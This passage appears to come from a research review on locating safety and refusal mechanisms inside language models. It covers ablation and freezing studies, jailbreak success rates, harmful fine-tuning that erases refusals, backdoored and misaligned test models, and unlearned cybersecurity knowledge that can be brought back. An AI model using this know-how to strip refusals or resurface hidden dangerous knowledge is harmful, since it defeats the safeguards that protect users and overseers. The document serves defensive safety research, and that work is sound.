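The removed components may still matter for refusal, since a component can serve both purposes. The subtraction can also add instability, because a small change in score may move a component near either cutoff into or out of the final region.

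Li and colleagues do not report a useful control, which would be to locate ten utility regions with ten sets of harmless instructions and measure the IoU of those regions. If it were also around 0.3 to 0.6, the instability would come from the scoring methods in general. If it were much higher, the case that safety in particular has no fixed place would be stronger.

### Prompts about drugs and prompts about cybercrime

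Because the outsider dataset made such a difference, Li and colleagues tested whether prompts with more similar meanings lead to more similar regions. They built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking. They used five of these datasets for SNIP and Wanda, and twelve for rows and columns. To measure how similar two datasets were, they turned each question into a vector with a text-embedding model and compared the datasets' average vectors.

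With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning led to regions that overlapped more. The correlation was between 0.51 and 0.77, depending on the model, the score and the cutoffs. With the search for rows and columns, it was only 0.12 to 0.28. Li and colleagues suggest that this search may rely more on patterns internal to the model and less on the meaning of the prompts.

The evidence for SNIP and Wanda is weaker than the correlations suggest. Five datasets make only ten pairs, and each dataset appears in four of them, so the pairs are not independent. Even if we ignore this dependence, SNIP's correlations in the 7B model are not statistically significant by the usual standard (p-values of 0.10 to 0.13). Wanda's are the strongest, with p-values of 0.01.

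Such a correlation also has two possible explanations. The model may have partly separate mechanisms for refusing different kinds of harmful request, or the scores may respond to vocabulary. Questions about drugs use different words from questions about hacking, so they activate different inputs, and Wanda's score depends on the size of those inputs whether or not they affect the refusal. Harmless questions on the same subjects, such as pharmacy and network administration, could help distinguish these explanations. If regions found with those questions differed in the same way, the differences would reflect the subject rather than the type of harm.

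### The layer method that did not replicate

The Safety Layers method has two stages. The first looks for layers that seem to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. The experimenter feeds the model 100 questions of each kind and records the vector at the last token after every layer. At each layer, the experimenter compares the angle between the vectors of two harmless questions with the angle between the vectors of a harmless and a harmful question. The two angles are about the same in the early layers. Somewhere in the middle of the model, the harmless-harmful angle becomes clearly larger, and later the gap stops growing. The layers where the gap widens are the first estimate of the safety layers.

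The second stage is meant to find their exact limits by exploiting mistaken refusals, as when a model declines to explain how to kill a Python process. The experimenter multiplies all the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counts how many of 731 harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refuses. Scaling up safety layers should produce more mistaken refusals, while scaling up other layers should dilute the effect. If the experimenter extends the range one layer at a time, the count should therefore peak at the last safety layer. (If the constant is below 1, the count should reach its lowest point there instead.)

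Li and colleagues repeated the first stage with nine new sets of harmful questions and four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. The curves were very similar every time, with the gap opening and leveling off at nearly the same layers. This result, the most consistent in their study, shows where harmful questions start to look different inside the model, but not which layers cause the refusal. Wei and colleagues had the same limitation when they probed attention heads.

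The second stage failed. The code for classifying answers as refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues counted refusals both with a keyword list based on the original paper's refusal patterns and with GPT-4 as a judge. Neither count matched the published number for the unmodified Llama-2. The Llama-3 counts also differed in size from the published ones, and in Phi-3 the lowest point seemed to be at the last layer, not where the original paper had put it.

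To decide which way of counting to trust, one of them labeled 100 answers from each unmodified model by hand. Besides the Llama figures given earlier, agreement with the hand labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 for keywords and 0.93 for GPT-4 in Gemma, and 0.87 and 0.94 in Phi-3. They used GPT-4 from then on. Keyword errors matter more for this method than for one in which ablating a region cuts refusals from nearly all to nearly none, because the location depends on small changes in the count from one layer to the next.

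They then repeated the second stage with two new sets of 731 questions from the OR-Bench benchmark. Llama-2's curves had several peaks, which conflicts with the idea of one continuous block. In both Llama models, the peaks for different datasets did not coincide. In Gemma, the curve for the original questions was too smooth to indicate a limit. In Phi-3, neither new dataset produced the expected low point.

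This failure to reproduce a procedure doesn't prove that safety layers don't exist. The original evaluation code is missing, so some of the mismatch could come from a different definition of refusal. But the peaks moved between datasets even when the same judge did all the counting, which the missing code cannot explain. Li and colleagues also made the method's task easier by taking the lower limit from the original paper and testing only the upper one.

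### No fixed region, or a blurred one?

Li and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the lack of convergence. The parts involved in safety may be spread across the model and vary with the input. A safety region may exist but lack a sharp boundary. Or, when one set of neurons is frozen, others may take over its function.

If many weights score close to a strict cutoff, a slight change in the prompts will move some of them across it. That would explain part of the results for single weights, including why the IoU in Llama-2-7B-chat rose when the cutoff was loosened from the top 1% of weights to the top 9%, from 0.29 to 0.42 for SNIP and from 0.57 to 0.72 for Wanda. It doesn't explain why a whole dataset from another source shifts the region more than another sample from the same source does. For that, the scores have to depend on what the prompts are about or how they are worded.

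Compensation is less relevant to these measurements because Li and colleagues computed the scores on intact models, with nothing removed or frozen for other neurons to replace. The closest equivalent is redundancy. If two groups of weights can each produce a refusal, small differences between datasets could determine which group scores higher.

The paper describes the study as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, not as a denial that they work in particular settings. The datasets were mostly in English, and the largest model had 13 billion weights. IoU counts shared positions without considering what the components do, so two regions could have an IoU of zero and still push the residual stream in the same direction.

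The most informative next step, which Li and colleagues also recommend, would be to test how overlap relates to behavior. An experimenter could ablate only the core common to all ten regions, then only the components found with a single dataset, and compare refusals in each case with refusals after ablating the same number of control components. If ablating the core alone ended most refusals and preserved utility, the low IoU would reflect noise around a real region. If ablating each dataset's own components worked equally well, many different sets of weights could be removed to break refusal, and no single set should be called the safety region.

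### Millions of candidates and a few hundred prompts

Some of the disagreement between datasets may be statistical error. Qwen2.5-7B has 1,060,864 rows in the gate and up matrices of its MLP layers, and a typical identification dataset has a few hundred prompts. If an experimenter tested each row for a difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the usual 5% level, about 53,000 would pass by chance even if no real difference existed, and a different set of prompts would produce a different group of false positives.

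*Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, August 2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks, makes this a main argument against NeuroStrike, an earlier method of choosing safety neurons. NeuroStrike trains a classifier on each layer's activations to recognize harmful prompts, then selects the neurons with unusually large weights. Because there are far more neurons than prompts, many combinations of weights fit the data equally well, so a large weight is poor evidence that a particular neuron matters. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, the classifier can rely on either one or divide the weight between them and still make the same predictions.

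*Tripwire* tests each neuron separately. (A "neuron" here is one row of a gate or up matrix, so an MLP neuron counts as two.) The researchers recorded activations at the last token of 200 harmful prompts, 200 harmless ones and 200 general-knowledge questions from MMLU. They discarded neurons whose average was not higher on harmful prompts and computed a p-value for the difference. Then they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons it selects. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

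p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and then accepts the first k neurons. Take ten neurons with p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and six above 0.2. The limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. An uncorrected test would accept four neurons, and the procedure accepts three.

A further filter removes neurons that are also active in ordinary tasks. If μₕ, μₛ and μᵤ are a neuron's averages on the harmful, harmless and general-knowledge prompts, its score is

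ρ = (μᵤ − μₛ) / (μₕ − μₛ)

and a neuron with ρ above 0.5 is out. With averages of 3 on harmful prompts, 1 on harmless ones and 2.5 on exam questions, ρ is 0.75, so the filter treats the neuron as generally important. The researchers rank the remaining neurons by how well each one separates harmful from harmless prompts, and keep the top 1,000 or 2,500.

To test the selection, they held the chosen neurons at their average activation on harmful prompts, which should make the model refuse, then did the same with NeuroStrike's neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate under four kinds of jailbreak fell from 33.1% to 1.1% with 1,000 of the new neurons and to 0.1% with 10,811 of NeuroStrike's. The quality of ordinary conversation, on a ten-point scale, fell from 6.60 to 5.22 with the new neurons and to 4.08 with NeuroStrike's. The new selection gave nearly the same protection with less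 damage. But NeuroStrike's set was more than ten times as large, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from controlling false positives and how much from the filter for ordinary tasks.

The filter probably affects the selection more than the statistical control does. The researchers note that harmful and harmless prompts differ statistically on almost every neuron, so the control has few false positives to exclude, and the ranking and the filter do most of the selecting. The differences may also have nothing to do with refusal, since the harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from a general instruction set with different subjects and wording. Statistical control reduces the effect of chance in drawing the prompts but cannot correct for a systematic difference between two sources. Such a difference caused the sharpest drop in overlap, when Li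 and colleagues added the original dataset last.

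## Whether safety has components of its own

More than four in five of the rows and columns that Li and colleagues found with all ten datasets also scored high on harmless instructions. Safety may have no components of its own, or it may depend on directions that many weights produce together rather than on individual rows, columns or weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none that were specific to safety.

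### Building a subspace from what training changed

A subspace is the set of all vectors that combine a few chosen directions, such as a plane inside three-dimensional space. Ponkshe and colleagues took their directions from the change that alignment training made to each weight matrix:

Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

They used SVD to find the top k directions of Δ_A and built the projection matrix P = U Uᵀ, where the columns of U are those directions. ActSVD does the same with a layer's outputs.

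They then fine-tuned the aligned model further, once on 20,000 math problems and once on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. If Δ_T is the change from one of these runs, the edited model is

W = W_aligned + P Δ_T

and contains only the part of the new learning that lies in the alignment subspace. If this subspace belonged to safety, the edited model should show most of the harm from the harmful training and little of the benefit from the math training. As controls, the researchers kept the same number of directions chosen at random from Δ_A, or taken from a random matrix.

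They measured utility as accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini rate the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5. In Llama-2-7B, harmful fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. When they kept the top half of the directions, the score rose 52% as much, to 2.61. The table gives this percentage for all five models, with the two controls averaged.

| Model | Math gain kept, top directions | Math gain kept, random | Harm kept, top directions | Harm kept, random |
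|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 7% | 44% | 25% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 23% |

In every model, the top directions had more effect than random ones on both math and harm. Half of the directions captured about half of the update (by squared size) whichever half the researchers kept, so the top directions did not contain more of the new learning. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes along the top directions strongly affect whatever the model is learning and amplify helpful and harmful behavior equally.

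"Equally" is stronger than the figures support. In Llama-2-7B, the top directions kept 29 percentage points more of the harm than random directions did, but only 10 points more of the math gain. The difference is similar in the two smaller Qwen models. The math percentages are imprecise, because the full gain in Qwen2.5-7B was only 7 points of accuracy and the paper rounds to whole points. The alignment directions may matter somewhat more for safety, but they clearly matter for math too.

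That is not surprising, because alignment training teaches a model much more than refusal. In Llama-2-7B, it also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 5% to 20%. To isolate safety, the researchers trained base models only on safe answers and built the subspace from the resulting change instead. They found the same pattern, but this training lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's chat model. Directions from a model with such weak safety training may reveal little about how a safe model refuses. The pattern also held in a Llama-3.2-1B model they trained with DPO.

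### Removing the directions and comparing them

To protect a model during fine-tuning, a developer would need to remove the harmful part of an update and keep the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then discarding the part of the update along the alignment directions. They report that harmfulness and math accuracy fell together, and that accuracy fell faster than when they discarded random directions. The paper's tables show both scores rising where the text describes a fall, so the exact figures are hard to use. They also repeated the test on ten individual layers of one Qwen model and found no layer where one score changed without the other.

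A safety subspace could still exist outside the top alignment directions. The researchers therefore compared the main directions of the alignment, harmful and math updates with each other:

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Here Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are the number of directions in each. This is the 0-to-1 similarity that Wei and colleagues used, extended to sets of different sizes. Chance can produce a high value, since two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of max(k₁, k₂) / d. In three dimensions, two random planes have an average overlap of 0.67, while two planes at right angles have an overlap of 0.5 because they share a line.

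The alignment and harmful fine-tuning updates were never the pair that overlapped most, in any layer of any model. One would expect them to be if safety had its own subspace, because they change safety in opposite ways. The harmful and math updates overlapped most. When the researchers replaced the alignment update with a safety-only update, the safety-only update overlapped more with the math update than with the harmful one.

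The harmful and math updates may be similar simply because both runs started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas the alignment update came from the developers' own, much more extensive training. This can't explain why the safety-only update was closer to the math update than to the harmful one, though the harmful run used only a fifth as many examples as the math run.

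SVD also ranks directions by size, not by their effect on behavior. Two updates could therefore share all their large directions but differ in one small direction that determines whether the model refuses. This is realistic because Orgad and colleagues ended refusal by removing a tiny fraction of the weights.

### Overlapping regions can still be separable

Ponkshe and colleagues made a similar comparison for activations. They used 5,000 math prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and recorded the model's internal vector at the last generated token. The activations for every pair of prompt sets overlapped more than chance would predict, but those for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the math prompts. Replacing the math prompts with harmless ones from a dataset about refusals gave similar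 results.

Two groups of vectors are linearly separable, in the usual sense, if a flat boundary divides them. The paper's overlap test does not measure this, although the paper concludes that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs". Suppose harmful prompts produce the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and harmless prompts produce (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Both pairs span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign of the first number separates them. Wei and colleagues probed attention heads and found that real models do separate harmful from harmless prompts.

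The results are evidence against the ideas that the main directions of alignment training affect only safety and that harmful prompts activate directions that harmless prompts don't. Safety could still depend on a boundary within shared directions, a nonlinear arrangement, or a sparse set of individual weights like the one Wei and colleagues removed. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find a direction that controls refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger assumption that safety has a stable subspace of its own, one that a developer could edit without affecting utility and that would survive further training.

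### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

The directions that SVD finds may not mean anything individually. The output vector of an MLP neuron is a more natural unit, because the network computes one activation for exactly that vector. But many researchers have doubted that neurons are meaningful units. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with overlapping sets of neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples of both superposition and single-concept neurons in language models.

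Superposition would make safety hard to localize. Zeroing a "safety neuron" would also damage any unrelated concepts it helped represent, and a safety concept could be spread over many neurons that each had a low score.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and Goodfire could not yet explain 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that most apparent mixing comes from neurons extending to neighboring concepts. One neuron,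 for instance, first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". The 90% figure is rough and depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

Plausible descriptions of neurons are easy to write, so Tigges and colleagues tested whether theirs could predict activations. Given a description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. They also found that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

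Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompt, those about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and those about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

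### Old neurons in new behaviors

If neurons have readable functions, researchers can ask whether fine-tuning creates new ones. Shone and Dunlap studied models deliberately fine-tuned to have flaws, such as backdoors (behavior that appears only after a trigger) and emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after narrow training). They compared each neuron in these models with the same neuron in the base model, and report that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining.

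Chen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about safety training after finding that five training runs changed nearly the same neurons. The flawed models did not learn to refuse, so they provide only indirect evidence about refusal. But if safety training also reuses existing neurons, the neurons behind refusal had other functions first and probably still have them.

Unlearning, which aims to make a model lose dangerous knowledge and keep the rest, is a second example. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that various methods had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. On multiple-choice questions, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first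 on most of the questions whose answers they had known before. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a separate Microsoft study in which changed questions and strategic prompts also exposed knowledge that standard tests had suggested was gone.

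In several of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the hidden answers rank first again. A few dozen neurons can therefore determine whether a model's knowledge appears in its answers, even though the knowledge must lie largely elsewhere. According to 凤凰网, four of the unlearning methods worked by strongly amplifying neurons that are active on all kinds of text. Training had thus changed a narrow behavior through neurons with no special connection to cybersecurity.

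### Larger models need more neurons per token

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, challenged Goodfire's claim that only a small share of neurons matters at any one time. The loss test by Tigges and colleagues covered a single mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They had kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen MLPs but left untouched another MLP that processes every token. Counting that one too, the share they kept was about 18%.

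The reply also measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons they needed rose in every family.

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
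|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers don't show how many neurons have only one function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. They also cover everything the model needs to predict the next token. A narrow behavior can depend on far fewer neurons, such as the roughly 200 that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. But refusing a request involves understanding it as well as choosing the opening words of the reply. If much of that understanding counts as part of the safety mechanism, the number of neurons involved could be large and grow with model size.

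A neuron with exactly one function can still contribute to many behaviors. A neuron that detects fraud might help a model both refuse to write a scam email and explain to a customer how banks catch scammers, so zeroing it could weaken both answers. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, that wouldn't show that any of them serve only safety. The overlap between safety and utility that Wei and colleagues found in single weights could also appear in perfectly readable neurons.

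Readable neurons would, however, make it easier to check what a method has selected. The top safety neurons that Chen and colleagues found in Llama-2 promoted words unrelated to safety, but the method they used to read the neurons' output vectors can miss effects that pass through later layers, so newer tools might give different results. The same check could show whether the "safety neurons" that Zhao and colleagues found with harmful Thai queries respond to harm or just to Thai.

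## Freezing, training and spreading the located components

The simplest way to protect located components during fine-tuning is to freeze them and train everything else. If these components are responsible for the model's safety, its refusals should survive fine-tuning. In a test by Wei and colleagues, most refusals did not survive. But *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that freezing helps, and Li and Kim report the same.

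### Freezing up to two-thirds of the weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples from Alpaca and froze the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the ASR on plain harmful requests afterward.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
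| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights prevented more than half of the damage with ten examples, but with 100 examples it preserved five refusals out of 100.

The second row is the hardest to reconcile with the removal results. Removing regions within the top 5% of weights by safety score had ended most of this model's refusals. Freezing 9.6% of the weights made practically no difference, even though it would have protected all of those regions if Wei and colleagues used the same scores here.

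Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism. In the three-neuron layer from earlier, a small change is enough to do this. On a harmful prompt, the layer's output is (5, 6), and the model refuses because the first number exceeds 4. If a developer freezes neurons A and B, fine-tuning can still change the output vector of neuron C from (0, 1) to (−0.3, 1). C's activation is 4, so it now lowers the first number by 1.2, to 3.8. The model complies although A and B work exactly as before, so preserving A does not guarantee refusal, even though removing A is enough to end it.

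### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

Li and Kim's freezing experiments are part of a broader argument that safety training has little to teach a model, because a model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge and reasoning to do so. According to their Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis, safety training teaches the model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few stock ways to refuse. They treat this choice as binary classification and infer that a small number of components should be enough to perform it.

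To test the first part, Li and Kim trained two versions of each of three Llama base models. They trained one on about 1,000 ordinary instructions and gave the other additional safety training. They then compared each model's internal vector for a harmful request with its vectors for the same request followed by the start of a refusal or the start of a compliant answer. The vector for the request alone was closer to the refusal vector in the safety-trained versions and closer to the compliance vector in the others. They describe this as necessary but not sufficient evidence for the hypothesis.

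The inference that only a few components are involved is weaker, because a choice between two outcomes can depend on any number of components, and this choice requires the model to recognize harm in requests on every subject.

Li and Kim sorted a model's units into four groups by removing units. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1.3% were safety-critical and about 71% were "complex", meaning that they matter for both safety and utility. The rest were utility-critical or redundant. When they repeated the sorting after fine-tuning, more than half of the safety-critical units had become complex. They conclude that fine-tuning improves utility by repurposing units that had served safety. But by their definition a complex unit still contributes to safety, so the new label does not show that the unit stopped doing so.

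### How hard did the fine-tuning push?

In their main test, Li and Kim froze the safety-critical units and the most important complex ones, about 7% of all units. In a second version, they froze all the complex units, which raised the frozen share to 72% in Llama-2. They fine-tuned on all of Alpaca (52,000 examples) or on Dolly, another public instruction dataset. The table compares their results with those of Wei and colleagues. Both groups used keywords to count refusals of AdvBench prompts.

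| Study | Model | Fine-tuning data | Frozen | ASR before | ASR after, nothing frozen | ASR after, with freezing | Share of rise prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 10 Alpaca examples | 67% of weights | 0% | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 100 Alpaca examples | 67% of weights | 0% | 94% | 89% | 5% |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B-chat | All of Alpaca | 7% of units | 0.2% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 46% |
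| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B-chat | All of Alpaca | 72% of units | 0.2% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B-chat | Dolly | 7% of units | 0.2% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 71% |
| Li and Kim | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dolly | 7% of units | 1.5% | 61.2% | 51.4% | 16% |
| Li and Kim | Mistral-7B-Instruct | All of Alpaca | 8% of units | 15.2% | 89.6% | 74.0% | 21% |

In Li and Kim's experiment, Llama-2 still refused about 95% of the harmful requests after training on the entire Alpaca set with nothing frozen. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, 100 examples from the same collection left it refusing 6%. The two groups must have trained the model very differently. This weakens Li and Kim's claim that their method is far more robust because it still worked after training on the entire set, while the earlier one failed after 50 examples.

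Results also differ for fine-tuning on the mathematics set GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0% to 41%, while Li and Kim found a rise from 0.2% to 5.4%. With Mistral, Li and Kim found the higher ASR, 97% compared with 79%. Promptfoo, a company that makes AI testing tools, attributes the loss of safety in harmless fine-tuning to settings such as large learning rates (the size of each training step) and small batches. Differences in such settings could easily account for gaps of this size.

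Freezing tended to prevent a larger share of the loss of safety when fine-tuning did less damage. This would make sense if refusal depends on the sum of many components' contributions, because the frozen components would still contribute to refusal and the rest of the network would have to change enough to outweigh them. Llama-3 was an exception after fine-tuning on Alpaca, as its ASR rose by only 12.7 points and freezing prevented just a quarter of that rise.

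The researchers also froze different components. Wei and colleagues froze individual weights. If they chose these row by row, as in their removal tests, about a third of the weights in every row could still change, so training could alter what any unit does. Li and Kim froze whole units, so a frozen unit's output could change only if its input did. They also ranked units by the difference between safety and utility scores, whereas Wei and colleagues apparently ranked weights by safety score alone.

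Li and Kim trained for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) when freezing components, so that the final training loss was no higher than without freezing. Accuracy on ten general tasks was also about the same, so freezing hadn't stopped the model from learning. But they mention training for one epoch with all the complex units frozen before switching to the lighter setting, so the results for 7% or 8% frozen may partly reflect much heavier freezing. In Llama-3, they also froze the first 12 of the 32 layers to save computation.

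The choice of measure matters most for Mistral. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, freezing lowered its ASR from 97% to 72% when measured by keyword matching, but only from 95% to 90% when measured by the judge model Llama Guard. Much of what freezing preserved in Mistral was therefore the wording of a refusal. For Llama-2, the judge's figures support a real benefit, including on HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests.

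### Would freezing other components work as well?

Freezing any part of a model limits how much training can change it, and a model with every weight frozen would keep all its refusals. Experiments therefore need to test whether freezing the located units preserves refusal better than freezing an equal number of other units. Li and Kim do not report freezing random units.

Li and Kim conclude that their result comes from choosing the right units and not just from freezing. They base this on a comparison with three methods, including LoRA, that freeze the original weights and train small additions. On HEx-PHI, GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating to 25% of answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca with LoRA, 16% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.5% after fine-tuning with the safety-critical and complex units frozen. LoRA is a poor control for this, though, because its matrices can change what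 every unit computes. Li and Kim also took the LoRA figure from an earlier study.

For a closer comparison, Li and Kim froze several regions found by other methods in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the model on Alpaca. The AdvBench column reports refusals counted by keyword, and the HEx-PHI column reports results from Llama Guard.

| Frozen region | Share of model | AdvBench ASR | HEx-PHI ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
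| None | 0% | 5.3% | 18.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues' search | 0.4% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues' search, enlarged | 6.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Li and Kim's units | 7.3% | 3.0% | 12.1% |
| Safety layers | 28.1% | 3.9% | 12.1% |
| Li and Kim's units, enlarged | 28.1% | 2.3% | 8.2% |

On HEx-PHI, three very different choices of what to freeze gave almost the same protection. The percentages imply a set of 330 prompts, so 12.4% and 12.1% differ by one answer. Each method may find something that matters for refusal, or freezing almost anything may give much of the benefit. Li and Kim's units did better on AdvBench and at the larger size, which is some evidence that the choice of units matters.

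*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* freezes its block of middle layers during fine-tuning and reports that this largely preserves security. It tests this on ordinary data, implicit attacks and data that plants a backdoor. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the block's boundaries with other prompts, so freezing a different block of equal size would be a particularly useful control.

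Li and Kim attribute the weak result for the smallest region to a difference in goals. Zhao and colleagues look for a minimal set of neurons whose removal destroys refusal, and such a set may be too small to sustain refusal by itself. Li and Kim look for the largest set whose removal harms safety without affecting utility. This distinction is sound and also applies to other regions that researchers have found by removing components.

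Some methods don't freeze any components. Yi and colleagues let fine-tuning change the located weights and restore them afterward. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) constrains the model's output instead of its weights, using a fine-tuning loss that discourages changes to the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. This protects the opening of a refusal no matter which components produce it, so the method requires no localization.

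### Training only the located neurons

Zhao and colleagues trained only the rows and columns they had located, rather than freezing them. Their repair method, SN-Tune, makes a single pass through 50 refusals. The table shows ASR averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The last column is for circuit breakers, a rival method that trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce harmful text.

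| Model | Before | After SN-Tune | After circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 98.8% | 5.3% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 100% | 13.5% | 92.5% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 100% | 13.8% | 87.5% |

SN-Tune appears to be a quick and effective way to make models safer. Training took two to four minutes per model, and accuracy on three standard benchmarks hardly fell in any model and often rose.

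The training result is weaker evidence that the neurons were safety neurons to begin with. To support that claim, the experiments would have to show that training these neurons works better than training an equal number of others, and the main experiments don't include this comparison. As in the removal tests, neurons that matter just as much for harmless text would be a better control than random ones.

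The results for base models make the control more important. A base model refuses almost nothing, so it has little refusal behavior to locate. Zhao and colleagues' search can still run on it, because the search uses only harmful queries, not the model's answers. If they ran it on the base models, as their description suggests, the neurons it found cannot have been implementing a safety mechanism before training, yet training them produced one.

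An experiment by Li and Kim supports the same conclusion. They trained only the least important 20% of the original Llama-7B's units on Alpaca. The model's score for the first reply in MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, rose from 1.3 to 3.5, compared with 2.8 when they trained every weight. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 32.2% to 33.7%, compared with 37.8% after full training. Units with almost no previous role can therefore learn much of a chat model's behavior. Li and Kim expect the same to be true of safety but did not test it. They also trained far more of the model than SN-Tune, which changes about 0.5%.

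SN-Tune is also easy to overdo. Ten passes through the refusals reduced both the ASR and the benchmark score of the Llama-2 base model to zero. The model had probably learned to refuse everything, or could no longer do anything else. Zhao and colleagues settled on a single pass, which avoids this. They don't report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the effects of too much refusal training would appear first.

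Zhao and colleagues' second method, RSN-Tune, is meant to make safety survive later fine-tuning. Li and Kim describe it as freezing neurons, but Zhao and colleagues describe training them in advance. They train only the safety neurons that are not also "foundation neurons", which the model needs for text in general, and then fine-tune the model on GSM8K as usual. They reason that mathematics training mostly changes foundation neurons and should not change the others much.

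| Training before GSM8K | Llama-2-7B-chat, ASR after | Mistral-7B-Instruct, ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 79% |
| All safety neurons (SN-Tune) | 38% | 72% |
| Only those outside the foundation set (RSN-Tune) | 26% | 41% |

All three versions learned the mathematics about equally well. The middle row is a good control because it shows that extra refusal training alone does not explain the gain. Choosing fewer neurons made the refusal training last better. For Llama-2, the 12-point difference between the two methods could be partly chance if the test had 100 prompts, as the whole-number percentages suggest. The 31-point difference for Mistral is much too large to explain that way. Measuring how much each group of neurons changed during the mathematics training would test the explanation directly.

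More recently, in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, Shi, Jin and colleagues look for neurons sensitive to adversarial behavior in open-ended answers. They report that these neurons play a critical role in safety training, and they use them for targeted tuning.

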